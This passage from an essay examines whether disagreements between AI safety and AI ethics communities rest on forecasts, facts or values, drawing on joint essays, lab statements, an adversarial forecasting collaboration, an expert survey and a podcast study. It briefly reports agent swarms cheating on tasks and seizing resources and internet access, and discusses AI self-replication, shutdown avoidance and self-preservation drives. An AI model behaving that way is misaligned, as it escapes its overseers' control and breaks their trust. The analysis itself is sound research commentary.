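| What do high scores on standard tests show? | Some are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research | They don't show that the real job will be easy to automate |
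| How much depends on alignment? | It is extremely important for strong AGI, because other controls will probably fail | It helps, but other controls will also help to manage AI's effects |

They still agreed on many policies. They wanted investment in alignment research and wanted people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They opposed giving current AIs autonomous control over critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons and government decisions. They thought developers should have to disclose their safety measures and submit to regular independent audits, whistleblowers and outside researchers should be better protected, and governments should hire people who understand the technology. They also agreed that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, and that a rapid, secret improvement in AI capabilities would be dangerous, so companies should quickly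 tell the public about capabilities and safety incidents.

The prediction only appears to fail here, because the forecasts differed less than the papers' titles suggest. All the writers thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the "AI 2027" team only barely thought so. None of them would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight by the end of 2029. The essay grew out of a workshop in July 2025 whose participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. So people who expected similar things of the next few years wanted similar things done during them, as one would expect if forecasts decide policy.

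Most measures on the shared list are also worth having under either forecast, and none requires anyone to stop building anything. An audit may be worth its cost whether the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% or 20%, but halting an entire industry is much harder to justify at 0.1%. The two worldviews do support different policies when the measures are drastic. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that AI does good and harm when people deploy it, so policymakers can worry less about how fast its capabilities develop and should work on resilience, the ability to adapt to effects that nobody can predict. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. The institute expects superintelligence to end in extinction by default, and calls for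 a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" to prevent it.

The agreement on policy in the joint essay rested partly on shared expectations about the near future, and progress in 2026 has already overtaken some of them. The essay said that AI would not be able to work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI, and that in early 2029 it would still be unable to discover new science independently. Axios reported in September 2026 that an unreleased OpenAI model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes swarms of autonomous agents that spent the summer coordinating to cheat on tasks and to obtain resources and internet access. Other shared expectations, such as people still doing most jobs in early 2029, may yet prove right.

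### The same forecast, different policies

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Axios quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and as saying that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Though both were seriously worried about extinction, they judged Anthropic's conduct differently. Hubinger believed the company was trying its best, while Coxon thought neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

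Lab leaders draw different conclusions again. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman do not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to labs that broke the rules. They do say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

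Others want governments to forbid superintelligent AI. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges them to act now instead of waiting for another "warning shot". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters that a pause was impossible because China would not pause, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". This dispute is partly about whether countries can cooperate, which is Newman's question.

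These people may have similar timelines, but their estimates of the danger range from a risk somewhat above 10% to extinction as the expected outcome. Some of the differences between the policies they favor may come from these estimates. A quarrel in the autumn of 2026 among people close to AI safety better shows what else divides them.

The quarrel was over "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the idea that anyone at an AI company who thinks it is recklessly building something that could end the world should quit at once and warn the media and governments. Scott Alexander, a blogger influential in AI safety, argued against it. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously. The controversial part is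 his fallback, "plan C", in which the more safety-minded companies would build up as large a lead as possible, use that lead to make their AI safe, and release the result just before less careful rivals caught up.

Some objections to this are factual. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a conditional version in which a company stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if its competitors don't follow. Whether such a pause is a good idea depends largely on how competitors would respond, and the two regulators in the earlier example disagreed about the same kind of factual question.

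Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a moral objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). His principle is to treat other people in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He argues that Plan C does the opposite, because anyone who believes they are one of the good guys can use the same reasoning to justify racing. One heading in Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) goes further and calls building something that might kill everyone "deontologically evil", meaning wrong in itself and not just because of its likely results. Someone who believes this could refuse to take part even if refusing did nothing to reduce the risk. But Mowshowitz also thinks the practical differences with Alexander are smaller than they first appear, since both support a global pause.

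Buterin observes that people who expect AI to be about as important as the industrial revolution will naturally want everyone to share in it, while people who think it might be able to destroy the world within three years will naturally be appalled that anybody is building it. Yet many people in the leading labs hold the alarming forecast and are building it anyway. In one part of his essay, Buterin therefore applies a version of the counterfactual test to himself. He sets it up correctly, asking how he would approach AI safety if he were more convinced of superintelligence but kept his moral outlook.

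In the pseudonymous forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) accepts a moderate existential risk and still wants superintelligence, because they think never developing it would be worse. That view rests partly on a value judgement about how much a future without superintelligence would lose, but also on a prediction that a pause would probably scare off investors and be hard to reverse. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) argues that a society that stopped developing AI would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting. If wolajacy agreed with Grace about this, much of the argument against a pause would no longer hold, even if the two still disagreed about the value of superintelligence.

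So people with similar forecasts can want very different things. Some of the difference comes from other factual beliefs, especially about what rivals would do, and some comes from moral views. However, nearly everyone in these examples belongs to the AI safety field or works at an AI company, so the examples don't show what an ethics researcher would want after accepting a short timeline.

### Can the "normal technology" authors stand for AI ethics?

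The joint essay does little to fill this gap, because Narayanan and Kapoor, though well-known critics of AI hype who wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, are poor representatives of AI ethics as a whole. In their September 2025 guide, they announced that they were shifting attention away from the present-day and near-term impacts of AI, the subject of their earlier work. The joint essay does not discuss discrimination, surveillance or exploited labour, and its authors agreed that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. We can learn something from their agreement about people with lower expectations of AI, but very little about people who think its owners are wronging workers and the public.

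Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, comes closer to representing those people. Watters (2026), *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to educators on 23 November 2026, attacks both accounts of the future. Watters argues that "doomers" vastly exaggerate what AI can do and ignore society's ability to respond. But Watters also sees "normal technology" as another story of inevitability, in which science and technology always move towards "progress" and everybody else has to adapt. Watters draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that scientists and engineers are not independent agents of progress, because they need the approval of owners and government agencies to do their work.

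Watters therefore rejects both a forecast and a prescription. The rejection of doom is a factual claim, and so is Watters's insistence that AI still doesn't work as advertised. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the year's progress in mathematics, though Watters's subject is education, and a proof of a famous conjecture doesn't show that a chatbot helps children learn. But the objection to adapting does not depend on AI failing. Watters calls AI a major societal problem "regardless of whether it 'works' or doesn't". *Present Company Excepted* (Watters, 2026) calls the claim that generative AI is here to stay "merely speculation", because societies can decide to put their time and money elsewhere. Watters points to school districts that have introduced moratoriums and bans.

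This makes Watters a better test of AI ethics than the joint essay. Watters and Narayanan both reject the forecast of imminent superintelligence, but Narayanan wants to help society adapt to AI and benefit from its spread, while Watters wants people to feel free to refuse it. They also differ over how well AI works today, which may explain part of the disagreement. But Watters thinks the essential question is who has the power to decide, and learning that AI works very well would not answer that question and might make it more urgent.

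Watters admits that this reading of Narayanan and Kapoor may be ungenerous, and on one point it is. They say a core premise of their essay is the rejection of technological determinism, the idea that technology by itself determines how society develops. All three agree that people can shape what AI does to society, but they disagree about what people should do.

### One policy, several reasons

People don't need to settle disputes like these before acting together. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people support the same policy or rule without agreeing on why. They recommend it when the underlying disagreement looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. Their best-known example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which people with different moral and political beliefs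 could all support.

They suggest several places where people worried about present harms and people worried about advanced AI could make such an agreement. Both might want researchers to think harder before publishing work that others could misuse, some because criminals could use it against vulnerable people and others because of the long-term dangers of openly developing advanced AI. Both might also want limits on systems that manipulate what citizens see and believe, whether they worry about the power of companies that profit from surveillance or about a single generation using AI to make its values permanent. Disinformation and military AI offer similar opportunities, and activists and lawyers with both kinds of concern had already worked together on military AI for years, alongside the Future of Life Institute.

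Agreement of this kind makes it harder to infer people's beliefs from the policies they support. Two people who both want independent audits may have different forecasts, different values or both. The joint essay is limited as evidence for the same reason, because its authors looked for measures that would make sense whichever of them was right.

Stix and Maas acknowledge weaknesses in the idea. If the parties don't discuss their reasons, they may not know what would make the agreement break down. A quick compromise can also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. A careless compromise may produce only a vague principle, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. They therefore recommend agreeing on concrete policies, such as a certification scheme with specified safety tests.

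The joint essay's authors all oppose giving current AIs control over critical systems. But the "AI 2027" team thinks it may make sense to hand over important decisions once developers have rigorously shown that their AIs are aligned or adequately controlled. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to keep the work of controlling AI and deciding how to use it. The agreement could therefore end once alignment succeeds, because the danger that united them would be much smaller.

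Torres predicts a similar break between AI ethics and AI safety. Many safety researchers oppose building superintelligence because they think it would escape control, and even the Future of Life Institute's proposed prohibition could be lifted under certain conditions. If everyone believed superintelligence was safe, many of these people might want to build it, while Torres would still object to it as a colonial project, so agreeing on the forecast would end their alliance.

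## What have studies of the disagreement found?

The people quoted so far chose to write about their own views, and few of them said what would change their minds. Researchers have studied the disagreement more systematically by paying people with opposite forecasts to argue for two months, surveying experts about the beliefs behind their level of worry, and using language models to analyse hundreds of podcast interviews. The results mostly suggest that people disagree about the danger of AI because they disagree about facts. But hardly any of the people in these studies clearly represent AI ethics.

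### Eight weeks of argument

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their views. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025 as "Belief updating in AI-risk debates".

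The project followed a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Scott Alexander and other readers suspected that the superforecasters had not had time to absorb the arguments, so the institute tried again with fewer people and gave them far more time.

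The institute recruited eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The institute found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which paid for the project. The sceptics read the case for worrying about AI and questioned experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Everyone debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

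The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe counted as existential if humanity went extinct or collapsed so badly that, for a million years, either the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
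| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After two months, the most worried sceptic was still less worried than the least worried member of the concerned group. It is unclear whether the debate caused the small changes in forecasts. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

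Simple misunderstanding does not seem to explain this. At the end, participants in both groups listed the best arguments for each side, and the lists largely matched. Both groups wrote, for example, that killing every human would be hard and that commercial incentives could make AI developers careless. But a person can state an argument accurately without feeling its force, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer than eight weeks.

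Adversarial collaborations also often end without anyone changing their mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in them whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and about 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of those scholars had at least been able to run studies together and learn when each side's theory held, whereas no experiment in May 2023 could have shown whether humanity would survive until 2100.

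### What would change a forecaster's mind?

Since the participants couldn't observe the outcome, they looked for cruxes, meaning questions about the nearer future whose answers would change their forecasts. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The institute turned 33 of them into questions that took participants about ten minutes each to answer, and four into questions that took about an hour. Nearly all the questions would have an answer by 2030.

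For each question, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it was. The researchers then calculated each participant's implied forecast if the answer was no, since the forecasts for yes and no, weighted by the probability of each answer, must average to the participant's current forecast.

A good crux has a reasonable chance of happening and would change people's forecasts a lot if it did. The median sceptic said the risk of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. But the sceptics put the chance of this at only about 0.25%, so they didn't expect to learn much from the question.

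The report gives an example of a crux about as good as a typical participant's best one. A concerned person starts with a forecast of 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer to some question will be yes. A yes would lower their forecast by 18.8 points, to 6.2%, and a no would raise it by 4.7 points, to 29.7%. Weighted by the chance of each answer, the forecast moves by about 7.5 points on average.

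A sceptic with a forecast of 1% might also find a question that has a 20% chance of being answered yes. Their forecast would rise to 3.37% if the answer was yes and fall to 0.41% if it was no. The average change would be less than one percentage point, but nearly as large as the original forecast.

To compare people who start so far apart, Rosenberg and colleagues score cruxes on a logarithmic scale. They argue that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more important than one from 15% to 18%. Their published scores match a standard measure from information theory. If a forecast changes from *p* to *q*, the information gained is

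*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)].

The value of a crux is the average of *D* over the two possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. For the concerned person, using natural logarithms, *D* is about 0.123 if the answer is yes and 0.006 if it is no, so the crux is worth 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.006, or about 0.029. An oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.562 to them, so the crux is about 5% as informative as the oracle. The same calculation for the sceptic gives between 9% and 10%. Even a typical participant's own best question would therefore leave most of their uncertainty unresolved.

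The researchers also looked for questions whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. The best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off, all outside the laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The researchers calculated how much closer the answer would bring each of the 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

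| | Blake, a sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Current forecast of existential catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast if the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Forecast if the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake and Yael disagree about how likely a yes is, so the researchers combined their estimates into a single probability of 22.17%, using the geometric mean of their odds. They report that the expected gap after the answer is 21.48 points, 5.35% smaller than the current gap of 22.7. Weighting the two possible gaps, 30.3 and 19.2 points, by their probabilities gives a different result of about 21.7, a reduction of roughly 4.5%. The 5.35% is a reduction on the logarithmic measure, and subtracting that percentage from 22.7 gives 21.48. By either calculation, the best shared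 question the researchers found would close only about a twentieth of the gap.

Learning whether testers had found the dangerous abilities would also narrow the expected gap between Blake and Yael, because both think a no is more likely and Yael would find a no reassuring. A yes would widen the gap, because Yael would become more worried and Blake would barely move. Blake is unusually hard to move, though. After a yes, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic gave a yes only a 1% chance.

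Learning the answers to some other questions would probably drive the groups further apart. The clearest example was whether, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk. The median sceptic wouldn't change their forecast either way. If the researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would go from 25% to 6%, and the gap would narrow. But both groups thought a no was much more likely, and a no would raise the concerned forecast to about 32%. Sceptics cared much more about whether superforecasters would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues don't think this is mere conformity. If people you trust change their minds, there is probably some new evidence that would also convince you, but this doesn't follow if you think those people reason badly. This resembles Kahan and Braman's account of trust, except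 that here each group trusts people who reason in a particular way. The sceptics, for instance, were much more wary of long theoretical arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues also did not measure the participants' political values.

Evidence might still close more than 5% of the gap, because the researchers may have missed better questions and didn't ask how people would respond to several surprising answers together. Arithmetic also limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that it will later be 1% or higher, because that possibility alone would put their current forecast above 0.1%. A sceptic's low expected movement therefore partly reflects their low forecast.

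The conditional forecasts were also unstable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about AIs killing increasing numbers of people, their median forecast of existential catastrophe after such events was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a version of the question, it was 17%, below their initial 25%. Perhaps some of them decided that early disasters would frighten governments into acting. But if an hour's thought can change whether such events raise or lower a forecast, people's predictions about how they would react to events deserve limited trust.

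### They agreed about capability but not about danger

The sceptics thought "powerful AI" about as likely as the concerned group did. Their median forecast was a 90% chance that it would exist by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 88%. Powerful AI was defined as AI that outperforms humans at the thinking required in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the two groups' final forecasts of existential catastrophe, 0.12% and 20% respectively, differed by a factor of more than 160.

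Giving people the same forecast might not reconcile them, because they can agree on when advanced AI will arrive and still disagree about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. An ethics researcher who became convinced that AI would soon do most office work better than people might mainly worry about workers, and still consider extinction extremely unlikely.

Rosenberg and colleagues identify four beliefs that explain much of the gap:

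- how long it will take to get from powerful AI to AI that far surpasses humans in every relevant way;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the danger.

The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed on several empirical questions. Sceptics argued that AI would need much better robots before it could take power in the physical world, and that many important tasks would still require humans even after AI could do more than 95% of cognitive tasks. The median sceptic also gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of its cost, a collective decision or some other reason. The median in the concerned group was 4%.

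Even dramatic economic growth would not necessarily bring the groups together. The concerned participants thought there was a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, compared with 2% among the sceptics. But both groups were internally divided over how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten participants said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw rapid growth as a sign that humans could control very powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

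*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found a similar division among AI experts over what kind of thing advanced AI will be. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety, and 111 responded, rating how strongly they agreed with nine statements. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The answers tended to fall into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that its catastrophic risks were overstated, that people could always switch it off, and that AGI should come soon. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and wanted more caution.

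The averages below are on a scale from 1, strong disagreement, to 5, strong agreement.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
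| Some AIs may have welfare that we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The safety researchers differ most from the others on whether catastrophic risks are overstated and whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, which are mainly factual questions. They also care more about the possible welfare of AIs, which is partly a moral question. But the exact numbers deserve little weight. Every average in the safety researchers' column is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that the column covers only seven people. Most of the survey's safety researchers had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so those with strong opinions about AI risk may be overrepresented.

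Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. This is the idea, which Häggström relies on, that almost any goal would lead an AI to seek resources and resist being switched off. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. That may help, but the survey can't show that ignorance makes people unconcerned, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The adversarial collaboration is a better test of whether ignorance is the cause, because its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could explain instrumental convergence. Their median forecast at the end was 0.12%.

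### They nearly agreed about the next thousand years

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked, at a participant's suggestion, about a wider range of disasters over a longer period. These included extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10. The two groups nearly agreed about whether at least one of these would happen within a thousand years, but expected it at different times.

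| Period | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The numbers for the separate periods don't add up to the totals because each is a separate median. The groups' expectations about when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future follow the same pattern. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

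Whether this counts as agreement depends partly on a person's values. Someone who cares equally about people in every century may find a disaster in 2300 as bad as one in 2080, while someone who cares mainly about people alive today will think the earlier one is far worse. Even the first person has a practical reason to care about dates, because a later disaster leaves more time to prevent it.

The definition of disaster also affects how far apart the groups appear. In a comment on the institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, by Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues (2024), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt called the focus on extinction confusing and possibly misleading. Greenblatt shared the concerned group's general level of worry but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI. Many safety researchers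 fear an AI that takes control of the world, but if it left most people alive, that might not meet the study's definition of an existential catastrophe. The gap remained under a broader definition, however. When asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group gave a median of 32% and the sceptics 1%.

The sceptics were more worried than the concerned group about one outcome. They gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause a severe fall in well-being by 2100, while the concerned group gave 2%. This outcome is closer to the concerns of AI ethics than extinction is, because it involves people using AI to harm each other. But it would mean an average life rating below 4 out of 10 across humanity, a global disaster far worse than a biased hiring system or an unjust arrest.

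### Does a lower forecast mean a weaker policy?

Several sceptics insisted that their low forecasts did not make them complacent. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought there should be "no difference in the policy response" to a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, because both were far too high.

A rough calculation shows why this is reasonable. The world population is about 8 billion, so losing 60% of humanity would mean 4.8 billion deaths. A 1% chance of that amounts to 48 million expected deaths, and a 25% chance to 1.2 billion. Either number would justify spending a great deal on prevention. If every affordable measure is already worth taking at 1%, no others would become worth taking if the forecast rose to 25%.

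The argument is weaker for very burdensome measures. Some restrictions might be worth imposing to avert 1.2 billion expected deaths but not 48 million, particularly if they also delayed new medicines or gave governments dangerous powers. Someone who wanted the same response in both cases would have to think that these burdens were small, or make the value judgment that a government's duty to prevent such a disaster doesn't depend on the expected number of deaths.

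This was one sceptic's remark, and the study's main questions were about what participants expected, not which laws they wanted, so we don't know how many of the others agreed. But the remark suggests that people can agree on policy despite a large gap in their forecasts, as the joint essay by the "AI 2027" and "normal technology" authors also showed. The median forecast of 0.12% for existential catastrophe is much lower than 1%, though, and might not lead to the same conclusion.

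### How much of the disagreement is about values?

The adversarial collaboration was poorly suited to finding disagreements about values because its central question was whether a particular event would happen. People can answer that without saying how bad the event would be or who should prevent it. The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues is better suited to finding disagreements about values because it examines the reasons people give in ordinary conversation.

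Koçak and colleagues extracted 1,943 conclusions, and the premises behind them, from what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models analysed each guest's remarks separately, and a third combined their results. The models also added premises that speakers seemed to assume but didn't state, which made up 42.5% of the evaluative premises. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting arguments and had no reservations about 196.

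The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic. The models judged whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions and, if not, which premises conflicted. For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued on the podcast that fears of catastrophic AI are overstated, while the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks that good AIs will help people defend themselves against bad ones. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to modify themselves and warns that people would get no second chance after an existential disaster. The study found only empirical disagreements behind this dispute.

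The next table sorts root disagreements (those that don't depend on any other) by type for three topics. Koçak and colleagues judged whether a type was unusually divisive by comparing its share of the root disagreements with its share of all the premises in the two arguments. The brackets show the difference between the two shares in percentage points, followed by its 95% confidence interval.

| Type of disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
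|---|---:|---:|---:|
| What causes what | 40.1% (+11.5; +6.4 to +16.9) | 37.8% (+8.7; +0.4 to +17.3) | 42.3% (+18.3; +3.3 to +33.5) |
| Forecasts | 25.7% (+15.0; +11.1 to +19.0) | 47.8% (+28.8; +18.4 to +40.2) | 10.7% (−1.4; −7.9 to +7.0) |
| Present facts | 19.0% (−19.6; −23.5 to −15.6) | 7.5% (−26.3; −32.8 to −21.1) | 6.9% (−27.3; −32.6 to −21.4) |
| Evaluations | 11.1% (−5.4; −7.9 to −2.7) | 6.7% (−9.0; −12.5 to −4.9) | 33.4% (+7.8; −4.8 to +20.6) |

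Definitions account for most of the small remainder. Unlike the table's other figures, the 33.4% for relationships is described by Koçak and colleagues as a share of all disagreements on the topic, including those that depend on other disagreements.

About 85% of the root disagreements over existential risk, and about 93% of those over jobs, were empirical, meaning that they concerned causes, forecasts or present facts. On extinction, people usually disagreed over whether a superintelligent AI would acquire dangerous goals of its own or remain an artefact that people could design to be safe. This resembles the division between "agent" and "tool" in Field's survey. On jobs, optimists expected new work to replace the old as it had in the past, while pessimists thought AI might break the pattern by taking over thinking itself.

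Values seem to matter more when people discuss AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, argued that conversational AI could reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measured benefits but questioned whether a relationship with a machine could be as valuable as one with a person. More data on loneliness wouldn't settle that question. AI companionship was the only one of the three topics on which evaluative disagreements were more common than expected, although the confidence interval includes zero because the sample was small (36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions).

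The topic therefore affects how much of a disagreement looks empirical. Koçak and colleagues mostly asked whether AI would be good or bad in some respect, and almost everybody agrees that extinction would be bad. If they had asked who should own advanced AI, or what companies owe the people whose work they use as training data, they might have found many more disagreements rooted in values.

Counting disagreements also doesn't measure their importance. Suppose two people disagree about nine factual questions and one moral question, and the moral one determines what each wants a government to do. Only 10% of their disagreements are about values, but settling the nine factual questions might not change the policy either person wants. The two advocates in the budget example had one normative disagreement, over how much weight to give present harm, and it was enough to keep them disagreeing even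 with a shared forecast.

Koçak and colleagues cite the adversarial collaboration as independent support for their conclusion that these disputes are mainly about causes and forecasts. The collaboration supports that conclusion on the narrow question of how likely catastrophe is. It is much weaker evidence that the participants had no underlying moral conflict, because they spent most of their time trying to explain and change each other's probability estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open whether personality, professional training and social incentives also helped shape those estimates.

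### Who took part?

None of these studies directly compares AI ethics with AI safety. The concerned half of the adversarial collaboration represented AI safety fairly well, but the sceptical half consisted mostly of superforecasters. An ethics researcher might, like the sceptics, put the risk of extinction at 0.12%, but for different reasons and with different views about what to do. A superforecaster can think AI will probably not kill everyone without believing that companies are exploiting workers, or that talk of extinction distracts from discrimination.

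Field asked respondents whether they worked in academia, industry or AI safety, but did not offer a separate category for ethics. Some of the academics may have studied fairness or surveillance, but the survey doesn't distinguish them from academics who were developing better algorithms. Most of the people Field contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so the survey is better evidence of what machine learning researchers think of AI safety than of what ethics researchers think.

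A less obvious problem with the podcast study is that it compares optimists with pessimists, and people in both AI ethics and AI safety are often pessimists. If one guest warned that AI would deepen inequality and another warned that it would escape human control, the study would not pair them, because both conclusions are pessimistic and they concern different topics. Even if it did, the conclusions would pass the test of consistency, since one person can believe both. The guests' real disagreement might be about which danger deserves more money and attention, and the study does not isolate that question.

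Koçak and colleagues mention people who call existential risk a diversion, and they chose jobs and relationships as topics partly because such critics consider them more urgent. But they divided the speakers on each topic into the hopeful and the worried, so an ethics critic who dismissed the risk of extinction could appear among the optimists on that topic. The critic's reasons would then probably look empirical, perhaps a claim that language models don't understand anything. The critic's objections to corporate power and to whose suffering society ignores would be left out, because those would belong to other topics.

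A more direct study would ask ethics researchers and safety researchers to rank policies under different assumptions, such as a 20% risk of existential catastrophe and then a 0.12% risk. It would need both figures because, as the budget example showed, people may disagree at one and agree at the other. It would also have to specify other facts, such as how well each policy works and whether companies would comply. If the rankings still differed, participants could explain why, which would help separate differences in values from factual assumptions that the study had overlooked.

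Such a study would depend on people knowing what they would want if they held a belief they currently reject, and the adversarial collaboration gives some reason to doubt that they do. Its concerned participants often expected that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts. But during the same two months, governments started paying more attention to AI risk, and several of these participants lowered their forecasts substantially.

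## Would they accept the same evidence for a forecast?

There is no record of past AI catastrophes on which to base a forecast. People in AI safety usually rely on theoretical arguments about what a very capable system would do, trends in AI's abilities, and experts' probability estimates. People in AI ethics more often ask for documented harm, measurements checked against real life, and testimony from the people affected. Stix and Maas suspected that the communities tolerate different amounts of uncertainty and accept different kinds of argument, and thought this might be hard to resolve. If they are right, the two sides would need to agree on what justifies a forecast before they could usefully exchange forecasts.

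### Reasoning about systems that don't exist yet

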